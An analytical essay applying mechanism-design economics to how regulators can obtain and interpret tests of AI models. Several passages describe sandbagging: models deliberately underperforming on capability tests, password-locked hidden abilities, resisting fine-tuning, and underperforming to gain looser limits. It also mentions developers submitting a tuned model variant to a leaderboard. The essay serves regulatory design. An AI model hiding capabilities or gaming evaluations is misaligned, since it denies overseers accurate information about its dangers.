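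The threat of a fine hadn't prevented the cheating. The legal maximum was $37,500 a car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars in the notice. If the software had saved Volkswagen $400 a car, a chance of just over 1% of paying the full fine should have been enough to deter it. But the company had reason to expect a much smaller fine. In a March 2016 statement defending itself against shareholder claims, Volkswagen pointed out that the largest earlier fine of this kind was $100 million for about 1.1 million cars, or roughly $91 a car. Even if detection had been certain, a fine of that size wouldn't have outweighed a saving of $400 a car. The penalty in the audit condition therefore has to be what the company expects to pay, not the legal maximum.

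Once Volkswagen had lied, a fine also couldn't do much to bring out the truth, because confessing was the surest way to incur it. The refusal to certify the 2016 models did give the company a reason to confess, since it couldn't sell the new diesels until it gave an explanation that the agencies believed. The threat was also credible, because the law already banned the sale of uncertified cars and the agencies only had to withhold certification.

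The road tests were necessary too. Without them the agencies would have had no reason to doubt the laboratory results, and would presumably have certified the 2016 models as they had the earlier ones. The tests gave them grounds to refuse, and the refusal seems to have led to the admission.

Volkswagen may also have confessed because it expected to be found out, since the California board was getting closer to the software by the summer of 2015. According to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, an employee told the board in August 2015, against his superiors' instructions, that some cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. The company's formal admission followed on September 3. The fear of discovery and the loss of the certificates probably both mattered, but Volkswagen had not confessed for more than a year after a damning outside test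 was published, while it could still sell its cars.

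## What changes when a capability can be hidden but not faked?

A diesel engine gives off nitrogen oxides whenever it runs, so researchers could expose Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads. An AI model's dangerous capability, though, may never show in ordinary use, because somebody has to ask for it in the right way. If a model writes a working exploit, the testers have proved that it can. If it doesn't, it may still be able to, because the testers may have asked badly or the developer may have trained it to fail.

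Ball and Kattwinkel borrow an illustration from the economist Roger Myerson: a good pianist can play badly on purpose, but a bad pianist can't play well. Auditions therefore work for a conservatoire looking for good pianists, but not for a charity offering free lessons to bad ones, because a good pianist who wants the lessons will play badly. A regulator is in the charity's position if it promises a quick release to any model that does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

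The unravelling described earlier would stall for the same reason. It began with developers proving their models were safe, but no demonstration can prove that a model can't do something.

A developer can sometimes fake a capability by training a model on the answers to a test or having a stronger model answer in its place. Developers have little reason to exaggerate a capability that would prompt a regulator to act against them, but a buyer who wants a capable model does have to worry about exaggeration.

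### How far a clean result should reassure the regulator

Let p be the regulator's estimate, before a test, of the chance that a model has the capability, and let d be the detection rate. A clean result can come from a dangerous model that the test missed, which has probability p(1 − d), or from a harmless model, which has probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pd. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the capability is therefore

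p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

For a high type's model, p = 0.7, so at d = 0.6 the formula gives 0.28/0.58, the 48% mentioned in the last section. A single test would need a detection rate of about 95% to bring the estimate down to 10%, where the low type starts.

Five clean results in a row at d = 0.6 would lower the estimate to about 2% if the misses were independent, but they won't be independent if somebody has hidden the capability. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites research showing that models can do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general benchmark scores, and that a password can restore the hidden abilities. A tester without the password could repeat the test many times and still get clean results.

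Suppose a quarter of dangerous models hide the capability so well that no available test finds it. The table shows the regulator's estimate for a high type's model after a run of clean results.

| Clean results in a row | If no model hides the capability | If a quarter of dangerous models hide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 56% |
| 2 | 27% | 46% |
| 5 | 2% | 38% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 37% |

More tests of the same kind soon stop helping, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the hidden capabilities.

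The regulator can learn more from a failure if the developer has less control over the test. Ball and Kattwinkel consider two alternatives to a test that people can fail on purpose. In one, people can skip the test, but the examiner sees that they did. In the other, they can't influence the score at all. The charity could find its bad pianists under either arrangement, for instance by giving lessons to those who play badly and none to those who refuse.

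Deeper access moves an AI test in this direction. Testers who can fine-tune the model don't have to rely on the developer to make an honest attempt. Testers with the weights can also add a little random noise to the model, which Bergemann and colleagues say might deter some kinds of deliberate underperformance. Deeper access won't remove the problem, since they also cite work in which models resisted fine-tuning by never trying the behaviour that the training was meant to reward.

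### Which false claims can a regulator catch?

Tests and other evidence may still rule out some false reports. Economists call this *partial verification*. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) models it by letting the messages available to a person depend on that person's type. Here, M(t) is the set of types that a developer of type t can claim to be without the evidence contradicting the claim.

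Suppose models have capability level 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the most dangerous. A developer can't claim a higher level than its model has, because the model would fail to demonstrate it. How far the developer can understate the level depends on what outsiders know. If they know nothing, it can claim any lower level. If they have a rough estimate of the model's training compute, the developer may be able to understate the level by one but not by two.

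| True level | M(t) if any understatement works | M(t) if outsiders catch large lies only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

In the middle column, M is nested, which means that if a developer can claim to be some type, it can also make every claim open to that type. M isn't nested in the right-hand column, because a level 3 developer can claim to be at level 2 and a level 2 developer can claim to be at level 1, but a level 3 developer can't claim to be at level 1.

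Nesting matters because the regulator can use it to work out which rules are worth considering. Normally the revelation principle applies, so anything the regulator could achieve with a complicated set of rules, it could also achieve by asking developers for their type and making the truth their best answer. Green and Laffont worked out for which M the principle holds.

To see why nesting protects it, suppose that under some rules level 2 developers do best by claiming level 1. The regulator could instead ask for the truth and promise level 2 developers the treatment they were getting by lying. A level 3 developer might then claim level 2 to get that treatment. But if M is nested, the level 3 developer could already have got the same treatment by claiming level 1, and it chose not to, so the new rules give it no new reason to lie.

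When outsiders can catch only large lies, developers have a new temptation to tell smaller ones. Suppose every developer wants to avoid giving access, and the regulator wants access only to level 3 models.

1. The regulator asks for the truth and demands access only from developers that report level 3. Level 3 developers report level 2, which the evidence doesn't contradict, and the regulator gets no access.
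2. The regulator instead demands access from everyone who doesn't report level 1. Level 2 developers now report level 1 and escape. Level 3 developers can't, because outsiders would catch a lie that large, so they give access.

The stricter rule gets the regulator exactly what it wants, but only because every level 2 developer lies. Similarly, a road authority that is happy for people to drive at 70 could post a limit of 60 if its cameras ignore the first ten miles an hour of speeding.

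Road authorities can tolerate this more easily than an AI regulator could. The AI regulator's public register would list every level 2 model as level 1, and an honest level 2 developer would have to give access while its less honest rivals released on schedule.

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, showed that the revelation principle holds again if the rules specify the evidence as well as the outcome. A level 2 developer could then report level 2 truthfully and undergo the check that used to go with a claim of level 1. It would pass, while a level 3 developer making the same report would be caught. The regulator gets the access it wanted and an accurate register. Ball and Kattwinkel draw a similar lesson from an example they adapt from Green and Laffont, in which the test for the middle of three types depends on which other type the examiner wants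 to exclude. A regulator should therefore choose its check based on which developers might falsely report a given level, even if another check seems more natural for that level.

### Underperforming to win more freedom

Bergemann and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems themselves. In their model, the agent is an AI whose type covers what it wants, what it can do and what information it gets. Its capabilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited". They assume that an agent able to pass for one type can also pass for any type that this type could imitate, so claims are nested and a revelation principle holds. Because the agent also acts after it reports, the rules have to deter it from combining misbehaviour at both stages, such as underperforming in a test and then using the freedom it gains to do something dangerous.

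The main application is to sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The original setup is abstract, but it could describe a company that lets an AI model order spare parts. The number needed each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the model can determine it. The model has a bias towards ordering too many, and the company can cap its orders. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the number ordered and the number needed.

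If the company knew the model ordered 40 too many, it would set the cap at 60. The cap would then apply whenever more than 20 parts were needed, and the average need on those days would be 60. If the model ordered only 10 too many, the best cap would be 90. In general, the best cap is 100 minus the bias, provided the model can handle orders that large.

Now suppose the company doesn't know whether it has a strong model, which can handle any order, or a weak one, which can't handle orders larger than 80. The strong model can deliberately fail a test of larger orders, but the weak model can't pass it.

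If the strong model is less biased, ordering 10 too many while the weak one orders 40 too many, the company would like to cap the strong model's orders at 90 and the weak model's at 60. A strong model that pretended to be weak would get the lower cap, and a weak model can't pass as strong, so the company can test the model, set the cap to match the result and do as well as if it had known the type from the start.

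If the biases are reversed, the company would like to cap the strong model's orders at 60 parts and the weak model's at 80. A strong model could then raise its cap by 20 parts by deliberately failing the test. Any rule that gives weak models a looser cap has this problem, so the company's best policy is to set one cap for both, which means it gains nothing from the test. If the two models are equally likely, that cap is about 71.

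Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing achieves the same result as knowing each model's capability exactly when the ideal cap never falls as capability rises. If bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best policy can put middling models under a common cap and loosen it only for models proven to be very capable. The paper is dated September 2026 and marked preliminary. These results cover only caps and assume the designer knows how bias changes with capability, though nobody has measured this relationship well for real systems.

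### From the model to its developer

The developer in the running example is a company rather than an AI, so the results need some adjustment, but the central asymmetry carries over. A developer can leave out the scaffolding, stop after a weak attempt at capability elicitation or train the model to fail, but it can't show a capability that its model lacks. Deliberate hiding is also easier to believe of a company, which can read the regulator's rules and work out what a test score would lead to. Bergemann and colleagues have to explain why an AI would behave as if it foresaw those consequences. They answer that it may understand its situation, or that repeated retraining may leave only the misbehaviour that escapes detection.

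Regulators could also use the kind of cap in the paper's result about caps, since a cap limits what the agent may do and requires no payments. Some of the paper's other results are less useful here because they rely on rewards that cost nothing and have no upper limit. A programmer can give an AI system a training reward of a million points, but a regulator has to pay bonuses from a budget and can only impose fines up to a limit.

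Three other differences weaken the comparison:

- The AI in the model has no participation constraint, while a developer can refuse to be tested or release somewhere else.
- The AI can understate its capability by any amount, while a developer's chips and spending may expose a large lie.
- The AI knows its own type, while a developer may have been fooled by its own model and pass on a false report in good faith.

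The most important difference is that a developer can refuse to take part, whereas the agent in the model is already taking part. Threatening to test without the developer is one way to get it to participate.

For a developer, the bias is the difference between how widely it wants to release the model and how widely the regulator would allow. This difference probably grows as a model becomes more dangerous, because the regulator wants tighter limits while the developer has a more valuable product and wants to sell it at least as widely as the last one. If so, a regulator that relies on the developer's own demonstrations can't do better than setting the same limits for everyone.

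The relationship could be reversed between companies if those with the strongest models also had the best safeguards and the most to lose from an accident. A regulator could then give developers a reason to show their capabilities by offering wider permissions to those that showed more. I would want better evidence than a company's own account of its safeguards before relying on that.

### Why disclosure can't leave a developer worse off

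*Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies people who can hide options but can't invent them. A civil servant who knows five workable reforms can show the minister only two. The minister can judge the consequences of any reform she sees, so the civil servant's only secret is which other reforms were possible. Gan and Li also mention a case close to ours, in which firms propose experimental tests to regulators. A developer knows which tests of its model are feasible and may keep quiet about the most revealing ones.

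Suppose there are three equally common kinds of developer. The first can offer only queries, the second can also offer fine-tuning, and the third can offer both of those and a study of the model's activations. If the regulator knew which kind it was dealing with, its decisions would give them payoffs of 2, 8 and 4, respectively. In this example, fine-tuning mostly clears models, while studying the activations mostly reveals faults that need fixing.

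A developer of the last kind would hide the activations and collect 8. To prevent this, the regulator must make sure a developer's payoff never falls as it discloses more. If the regulator's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred payoff, it does best by leaving the three developers with payoffs of 2, 6 and 6.

Gan and Li prove that when the sets of options are nested, the best policy always treats developers as it would with full information over some ranges and gives them all the same payoff over others. Where payoffs are equal, the regulator also has to leave some of what it learns unused. In this example, the regulator sees the faults in the activations but leaves the developer with a payoff of 6 instead of 4, because otherwise it wouldn't have seen the faults.

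The regulator has more power if it already knows what the developer could disclose. It can then promise the harshest available treatment for anything less than full disclosure, a policy Gan and Li call "shoot-the-agent". Former staff who describe an unreported test could therefore help the regulator even if they don't have the results.

How harsh that treatment can be depends on what the regulator can do alone. In the running example, the regulator can bring the developer down to −20 with an outside test, but only to 0 without one. Gan and Li find that gaining more of these default options never hurts the side that has them, and can leave the other side no better off, and possibly worse off, whatever its type. Their result assumes that the regulator can commit to its policy.

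In the running example, the high type loses 15 after giving access, while the low type loses 2. The losses differ only because testers with access find the capability whether or not the developer wants them to. A high type that could hide it would also lose 2. When developers can hide capabilities, the regulator can treat disclosed dangers more harshly only to the extent that it can catch and penalise developers that don't disclose them, as with the audits in the last section.

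### When the evidence is a sample of answers

A regulator that sees only a model's answers can't enforce every rule it might like, even when no capability is hidden. Singh and colleagues studied a regulator that charges an entry fee and offers licences that pay according to test results. They asked when such a scheme can keep out every provider that breaks a rule and keep every provider that follows it.

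Their answer concerns the model's evidence distribution, which is how often each test result would occur in the long run. A perfect scheme exists if and only if the distributions that break the rule form a closed convex set. "Convex" means any random blend of two distributions that break the rule also breaks it. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a borderline case counts as breaking the rule.

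Checklists usually don't meet this condition. Suppose each answer in a test either does no harm, gives dangerous help with pathogens, or gives dangerous help with hacking. A checklist requires each kind of dangerous help to appear in less than 5% of answers.

| Service | Dangerous help with pathogens | Dangerous help with hacking | Meets the checklist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 8% | 0% | No |
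| Model B | 0% | 8% | No |
| Each question goes to A or B at random | 4% | 4% | Yes |

Each requirement would be enforceable alone, because blending two models that give too much help with pathogens can't bring the amount of help below the limit. Enforcing both together is a problem because a provider fails if it breaks either one, but blending a model that breaks one with a model that breaks the other may produce a blend that breaks neither.

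Suppose the entry fee is 10. To keep out A and B, the regulator must ensure that neither expects to earn more than 10 from any licence. The blend earns the average of what A and B would earn, so it can't expect more than 10 either and stays out, even though it meets the checklist. If the regulator improves a licence until the blend earns 11, at least one of A and B will earn 11 or more from the same licence and enter.

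When the failing set is closed and convex, the regulator avoids this dilemma. For any provider outside the set, it can find a licence that pays that provider more than the fee on average but pays no failing provider more than the fee.

A regulator with a checklist can avoid the problem by treating every blend of failing models as a failure. In the example, this turns the two 5% limits into a combined limit of 5%, which would also reject a single model with 3% in each category, even though it meets both original requirements. The regulator could instead replace the checklist with a weighted total of the two kinds of dangerous help. That rule is enforceable, but a model could offset giving more dangerous help with pathogens by giving less with hacking.

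Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that blended three prohibited distributions equally. The regulator granted the provider a licence when it tested the blend against each of the three separately, because the blend did not resemble any one of them closely enough, but did not grant one when it tested against all possible blends of the three.

A blended service's average rate of dangerous help is a poor measure of its danger, because users can keep trying. The service does give less dangerous help of each kind than the worse of its two models, but somebody who wants help with a pathogen can ask the same question ten times and will almost certainly reach model A at least once.

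In another experiment, the providers' models told waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds in the training data appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background, and the regulator wanted to keep out models that did this. A simple limit on accuracy for the worst-served group would not have met the condition, so Singh and colleagues built a convex set of failing distributions by hand. With an entry fee of 15, the compliant model's licence grew to the maximum of 250 as results came in, while the other model never earned back its fee. The difference came mainly from the hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

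These results assume that the test answers reflect what the model does after release. If a developer has hidden a capability perfectly, the model's test answers have the same distribution as a harmless model's. No licence based on those answers can then pay the harmless model's developer more than the other developer, however large the sample. The regulator would need other evidence, such as the weights or the developer's records.

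### What the threat can and can't bring out

Suppose the high type in the running example can train its model to hide the capability from anyone who gets access. It is then as willing as the low type to accept the offer of 5. The testers find nothing in either type's model, so the regulator's estimate stays at 40% even though both types accepted.

The regulator does better if it asks for things whose delivery it can check.

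| What the regulator wants | Can it check that it has got it? | What the threat can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A version without filters, permission to fine-tune, enough time | Mostly | Can obtain it if refusal would lead to a damaging outside test |
| Internal results that show a dangerous capability | Only with the logs, or by finding the capability itself | Can obtain them if the developer expects to be caught hiding them |
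| Proof that the model lacks the capability | No, because no test can prove it | Can obtain a record of how hard the developer looked |
| Capabilities the developer has not discovered | No | Can obtain the access that testers need to look for them |

A record of the developer's own search for a capability can be quite informative. Suppose specialists spent two months fine-tuning a model on virology and it still couldn't help an amateur. If the model had the capability, that work was probably much more likely to reveal it than a week of queries. The regulator can inspect the training runs and repeat a few of them. It still has to decide how much the work lowers its estimate of the chance that the model has the capability, and the developer knows better than anyone which methods the specialists didn't try.

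## Can the threat make developers test less or share less?

So far, the developer in the running example has known its type without testing. In practice, it has to pay specialists to look for a dangerous capability, and it decides how hard they look. If it must hand over whatever they find, it may prefer that they find less.

### Choosing not to know

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied a seller who can test a product before selling it. They found that the seller will test and disclose the results unless the law makes disclosure mandatory, in which case it might not.

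Testing is free in their model, so when disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a seller who shows no results of hiding bad ones. This unravelling leads him to test and show what he finds. If the law requires him to disclose any test results, a law-abiding seller who shows none can't have tested. Buyers then have no reason to think his product is worse than average, so he can skip the test.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let the cost of testing vary between firms. If a firm must disclose what it learns, a test is worth

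E(π(h)) − π(E(h)),

where h is the harm the product is expected to do and π is the firm's profit when consumers believe in that level of harm. The first term is the average profit over all the results the firm might have to announce. The second is its profit if it never looks and consumers assume average harm. A test is worth more under voluntary disclosure, because the firm can bury a bad result and pass for one that never looked. More firms then test, and consumers hear more good news but no bad news. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society.

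Suppose our developer doesn't yet know its type and, like the regulator, puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 40%. An internal evaluation would reveal whether the chance is 10% or 70%. The regulator offers 5 for access, as before.

| | Developer runs the evaluation | Developer doesn't run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator can't test from outside | 1.5, less the evaluation's cost | 0 |
| Regulator can test from outside | −3.5, less the evaluation's cost | 0 |

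Without the threat, a developer that has run the evaluation accepts if it is a low type, earning 3, and refuses if it is a high type, earning 0. The average is 1.5, so a developer will pay up to that much for the evaluation. With the threat, a high type that has run the evaluation has to accept and lose 10, which lowers the average to −3.5. A developer that hasn't run it can still refuse safely because its refusal reveals nothing, so it would turn down the evaluation even if it were free.

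The bottom row assumes that the regulator can tell which developers have run the evaluation. If it can't, a developer that has run it may have to give access like everyone else, and the developer expects to lose 3.5 with or without the evaluation. It still has no reason to pay for the evaluation, because the result won't change its answer to the regulator.

If the developer stays ignorant and refuses, the regulator's average gain falls from 15 to zero. The regulator could raise its offer to just over 8.5, the average cost of access, and still gain almost 11.5, but its testers would have no internal results to start from.

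Developers also test for other reasons, such as finding faults and impressing customers. The bank will pay more for a model that rarely breaks its software, so the developer will test for that anyway. Pathogen evaluations add much less to sales, and a worried legal department would probably cut them first.

Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers gather too much information when disclosure is voluntary, and that they should have a duty to disclose. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, argue that this result depends on the buyer and seller starting out equally well informed. Their example is a woman who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects water under the foundations. A surveyor could confirm it, and somebody could then repair the damage. If she must disclose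 the survey, she has a reason not to commission one, because without it buyers may assume the house is better than it is. Under the same duty, owners who expect good news commission surveys that nobody needs. Like the woman, a developer with worrying early results might skip a thorough virology evaluation.

### When tougher enforcement backfires

In the earlier audit example, doubling the penalty deterred as much as doubling the number of tests. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) shows that this kind of equivalence can fail when firms choose whether to test. The paper models an agency that searches for withheld test results and fines firms when it finds them. If the agency is good at this and finds nothing, the public becomes more confident in the firm, even if the firm never tested its product. Better monitoring therefore gives firms more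 reason not to test. They conceal less but also test less, and the drop in testing can be large enough that extra monitoring does harm even when it costs nothing.

In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) found that a seller discloses less often as damages for withholding information rise, presumably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A fine paid to the government wouldn't have this effect.

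The regulator can avoid some of the problem by penalising what an outside test finds in the model instead of what the developer knew and hid. In the example with a detection rate of 0.6, the bonus is 2.5 and the charge is 39.2. A developer that knows its type then expects to lose nothing if it is low and 15 if it is high, an average of 7.5. A developer that hasn't looked and reports "low" also expects to lose 7.5, so ignorance no longer gives it an advantage. If the charge were somewhat larger, a developer that hasn't looked would pay up to 1 to find out its type.

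There is better evidence of firms hiding results than of firms avoiding tests. Dahm and colleagues cite Merck, which withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 and was later found to have failed to warn of its dangers. A 2007 US law requires companies to post the results of clinical trials or face fines of up to $10,000 a day, but campaigners complained that the Food and Drug Administration rarely imposed the fines. Dranove and Jin suggest in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose every finding. This would be hard to prove in court because the skipped studies would have produced no results to uncover.

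### What happens after the developer agrees

A developer that gives access today will probably face the same regulator with its next model. If the regulator will use what it learns from that access to demand more, the developer has a reason to hold back now. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The usual example is a worker who beats a target, gets a higher one the next year and so stops beating targets.

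In the running example, the ratchet effect can ruin the threat by making the low type refuse access. At b = 5 the low type gains 3 by giving access. Suppose it expects the regulator to learn how quickly the developer's staff can set up a test and which questions get past the developer's filters, and then to impose terms on the next model that cost the developer 4 more. The low type would then lose 1 by giving access, so it would refuse, and the high type could safely refuse too. To make the low type willing again, the regulator has to offer just over 6 instead of just over 2.

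*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) studies a designer who can commit to the current rules but not to later ones. A designer who could commit permanently could ask people for the truth and promise not to use it against them. Without that promise, people may lie because they expect the designer to exploit a truthful answer.

Their solution is to treat what the designer learns as part of the design. The agent reports its type to a communication device, which could be a trusted intermediary. The device gives the designer only a belief about that type, and the decision for the current period depends on that belief. Doval and Skreta prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only rules of this form in which the agent takes part and tells the truth. But the rules must also account for the fact that the designer will use what it has learned to do whatever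 suits it best in the next period.

An independent laboratory could play this part in AI testing by seeing the full results and telling the regulator only whether the danger was above an agreed level. The regulator couldn't tighten later terms based on details it had never received. But the regulator would also make cruder decisions about the current model, since it would have to treat a borderline case like a very dangerous one. Doval and Skreta find a similar drawback in an example with two purchases, where the seller may deliberately group some buyers together in the first purchase and supply them with too much or too little.

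The regulator may also fail to deliver the inducement once it has tested the model, which economists call *hold-up*. If the low type thinks the regulator will keep its promise with probability s, it accepts the offer of 5 when 5s is more than 2, so s has to be above 40%. If the regulator offers only 2.5, s has to be above 80%. The threat lets the regulator offer less, but developers then have to trust it more to accept.

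### A regulator nobody can be sure of

Some regulators are better protected than others from ministers who want to break the regulators' promises, but developers may be unable to tell which ones. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) finds that a regulator may then gain nothing from being better able to keep its promises.

Li's main example is a company that borrows from an investor. If the company defaults, a court gives its assets to the investor, so the company repays only when it owes no more than those assets are worth. Suppose four in five companies have assets worth at least 0.75 and the rest have assets worth 0.1. Only the company knows which kind it is. The company earns twice the amount it borrows.

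1. Suppose every company offers 50% interest. The investor allows for defaults and lends 0.2. A solid company repays 0.3 and is left with 0.1, while a weak one gives up its assets and is left with 0.3.
2. A solid company could offer just under 20% instead. An investor who was sure of repayment would still lend almost 0.2, and the company would keep about 0.16.
3. A weak company wouldn't make that offer. It never pays the interest, so a lower rate does it no good, and it would get slightly less money to default on.
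4. The investor should therefore conclude that the lower offer comes from a solid company. Solid companies switch to it, and the arrangement at 50% collapses.
5. The lower offer doesn't last either. Once it marks a company as solid, an investor will lend little to a company that offers anything else, so weak companies copy it.

In the only stable arrangement, everyone offers about 9%, the highest rate at which a weak company would still repay. Every company then borrows about 0.09 and keeps 0.083. If investors could see the assets, a solid company would borrow 0.5 and keep 0.25.

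Li proves a general version of this result and extends it to government agencies that may refuse to pay a supplier. Each agency gets the terms that suppliers would give the agency with the weakest reason to pay, so reforms help only if they improve the worst case. In the example, raising the weak companies' assets from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase what every company keeps to about 0.14, while making the solid companies richer would not change what any company keeps.

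By this argument, a sincere promise from a regulator's director won't help if developers think a minister might overrule her. A law that delivered the inducement automatically could help, because it would bind even the least reliable government.

The result depends on the investor reasoning as in step 4, which applies the intuitive criterion. It also assumes a single encounter. Li notes that earlier papers on repeated relationships reach the opposite conclusion. A regulator deals with the same few developers repeatedly, so it could build a reputation, although a change of government might destroy it. The result also concerns promises, so we can't infer from it whether developers would believe a threat to test.

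### Ways around the offer

At b = 5, a high type loses 10 by giving access and 20 by refusing. It would prefer any other option where it loses less than 10.

If the rules apply only at release, a developer could keep the model inside the company and use it for its own research without giving anyone access. Keeping a model internal wouldn't necessarily keep the public safe, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal. That incident isn't evidence of evasion, though, because developers have to run their models internally to build them. To close this route, a regulator would have to ask for access during development, and would need records of computing power to know which models existed.

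A developer can also release its model in another country instead. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next Llama models that handle images as well as text from the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty. The dispute was mainly about data protection, so it shows that a developer will give up a large market over regulation, but not that it would do so to avoid testers. If the weights are public, withholding a licence from one country does little to protect people there from misuse elsewhere.

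The easiest response may be to accept the offer but give testers a weaker version of the model or too little time. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in laboratory tests than on the road. The clearest AI case is from April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It ranked near the top, but the public version later ranked far lower. A developer facing a regulator would instead want a lower score on dangerous capabilities.

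A developer that picks its own evaluators could also approach several and publish only the best result. Dranove and Jin describe research on sellers who do this with certifiers. The published ratings are then biased even if every certifier is honest. *Test Design* adds that sellers who choose what information to provide are likely to favour simple pass/fail tests. A regulator that accepts a pass/fail result should therefore set the pass mark itself.

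### What the regulator can change

The most direct reply is to require developers to do the internal evaluation. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would not reduce testing if the government could perfectly control how much firms tested. But real requirements are narrow. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. An AI regulator would have to update its list of tests for every new kind of model and check that developers seriously tried to elicit the model's capabilities. A developer could comply by doing the minimum and still learn very little.

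A register of tests would be less intrusive. Dahm and colleagues discuss clinical trial registries, which make a company's decision to run a trial visible before anyone knows the result. A developer could similarly register each major evaluation in advance. The regulator would then know which developers had tested, but it would have to decide which of a company's many informal experiments counted. A public register could also help a developer prove that it hadn't tested, so it works best alongside a required minimum of testing.

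The regulator can instead reward developers that report their own bad findings, perhaps with a shorter delay or a lighter penalty. At b = 5, the evaluation leaves the developer 3.5 worse off on average. Half of developers are high types, so a credit worth 7 to each high type that reports its result would cancel this loss, and a slightly larger one would also cover the evaluation's cost. Cancelling the loss lowers the regulator's average gain from 15 to 11.5, the same as if it paid an ignorant developer 8.5 for access, but its testers now start with the developer's results. The regulator also has to be more lenient with the models that worry it most, which could weaken the developer's reason to make them safer.

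Limiting how the regulator uses results would address the ratchet effect. If the regulator could use a finding only to decide on the model it came from, the low type would no longer fear harsher terms next time, and an offer of just over 2 would be enough again. But the regulator might then find a weakness common to many models and be unable to use that finding when setting rules for the next one. Few ministers would keep to such a limit after finding something really dangerous, so it would need an exception for emergencies, and developers would worry about how broadly the regulator might interpret that exception.

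One compromise is to delay disclosure. Bar-Gill and Porat propose a rule under which a seller must disclose what she knows, but only after the contract is signed. This encourages more investigation than requiring disclosure before the sale, but less than leaving disclosure voluntary. A regulator could likewise settle the inducement and the conditions of access before the developer has to hand over its internal results. The regulator could not then adjust those terms in light of the results, and the developer would still have to disclose them before release.

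Keeping results confidential reduces what a developer loses by granting access. If it cut the high type's loss from 15 to 8, the average payoff after an evaluation would rise to zero, so the developer would no longer lose by evaluating. But the bank would learn nothing from the regulator's tests, and outside researchers couldn't check whether the regulator had acted on them. The regulator would also need to keep the right to publish what it finds when it tests without the developer, because a developer would have less to fear from refusing access if those results were confidential too.

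## How have governments obtained access in practice?

Governments have got most of their access to unreleased models by asking for it. Developers in Britain and the United States take part voluntarily, while the European Union can fine them for ignoring some of its requests. Public accounts give several reasons why developers agreed, but no account describes a developer agreeing because a government had threatened to test without the developer's cooperation. A government could have made such a threat privately, and a developer that gave in would have little reason to say so.

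A threat to test without the developer's cooperation would have worked only if an outside test could finish in time, the test would hurt the developer, the offer attracted developers with little to hide, and the government would act on a refusal.

### Britain's voluntary access

At the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of models, as Jackson (2024) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Leading developers promised to cooperate but faced no penalty for breaking that promise.

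In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had yet to let Britain's new institute, now AISI, test a model before release. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how to run such tests. The institute then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. The two sides may have needed time to agree on a procedure, which would explain the delay even if the pressure on Anthropic hadn't changed.

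AISI now routinely tests advanced models before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and attributed this to its "trusted relationships" with developers.

AISI also has more to offer than most testers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AISI can employ specialists a developer might otherwise struggle to hire. In the running example, their help would be part of the inducement, *b*, and a low-type developer could value it enough to accept.

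But even these specialists can't test a closed model before its release without the developer's help, so Britain couldn't credibly threaten to do so.

### The American agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums in which they agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. The memorandums weren't legally binding. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute's expertise would help the company test its models rigorously. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said he hoped the work would give the rest of the world a framework to build on.

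Kwon had another reason to welcome a federal tester. Eight days before the announcement, he had written to a California senator to oppose SB 1047, a state bill that would have required outside audits of the largest models, and argued that the federal government should make such rules instead. California's legislature passed the bill in the same week as the agreements, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Fear of the bill explains why OpenAI signed better than it explains why Anthropic did, because Anthropic had told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

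Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers were supplying versions with reduced safeguards. The Decoder adds that the new agreements allow testing in classified settings, where government specialists can presumably use knowledge that company staff aren't allowed to see.

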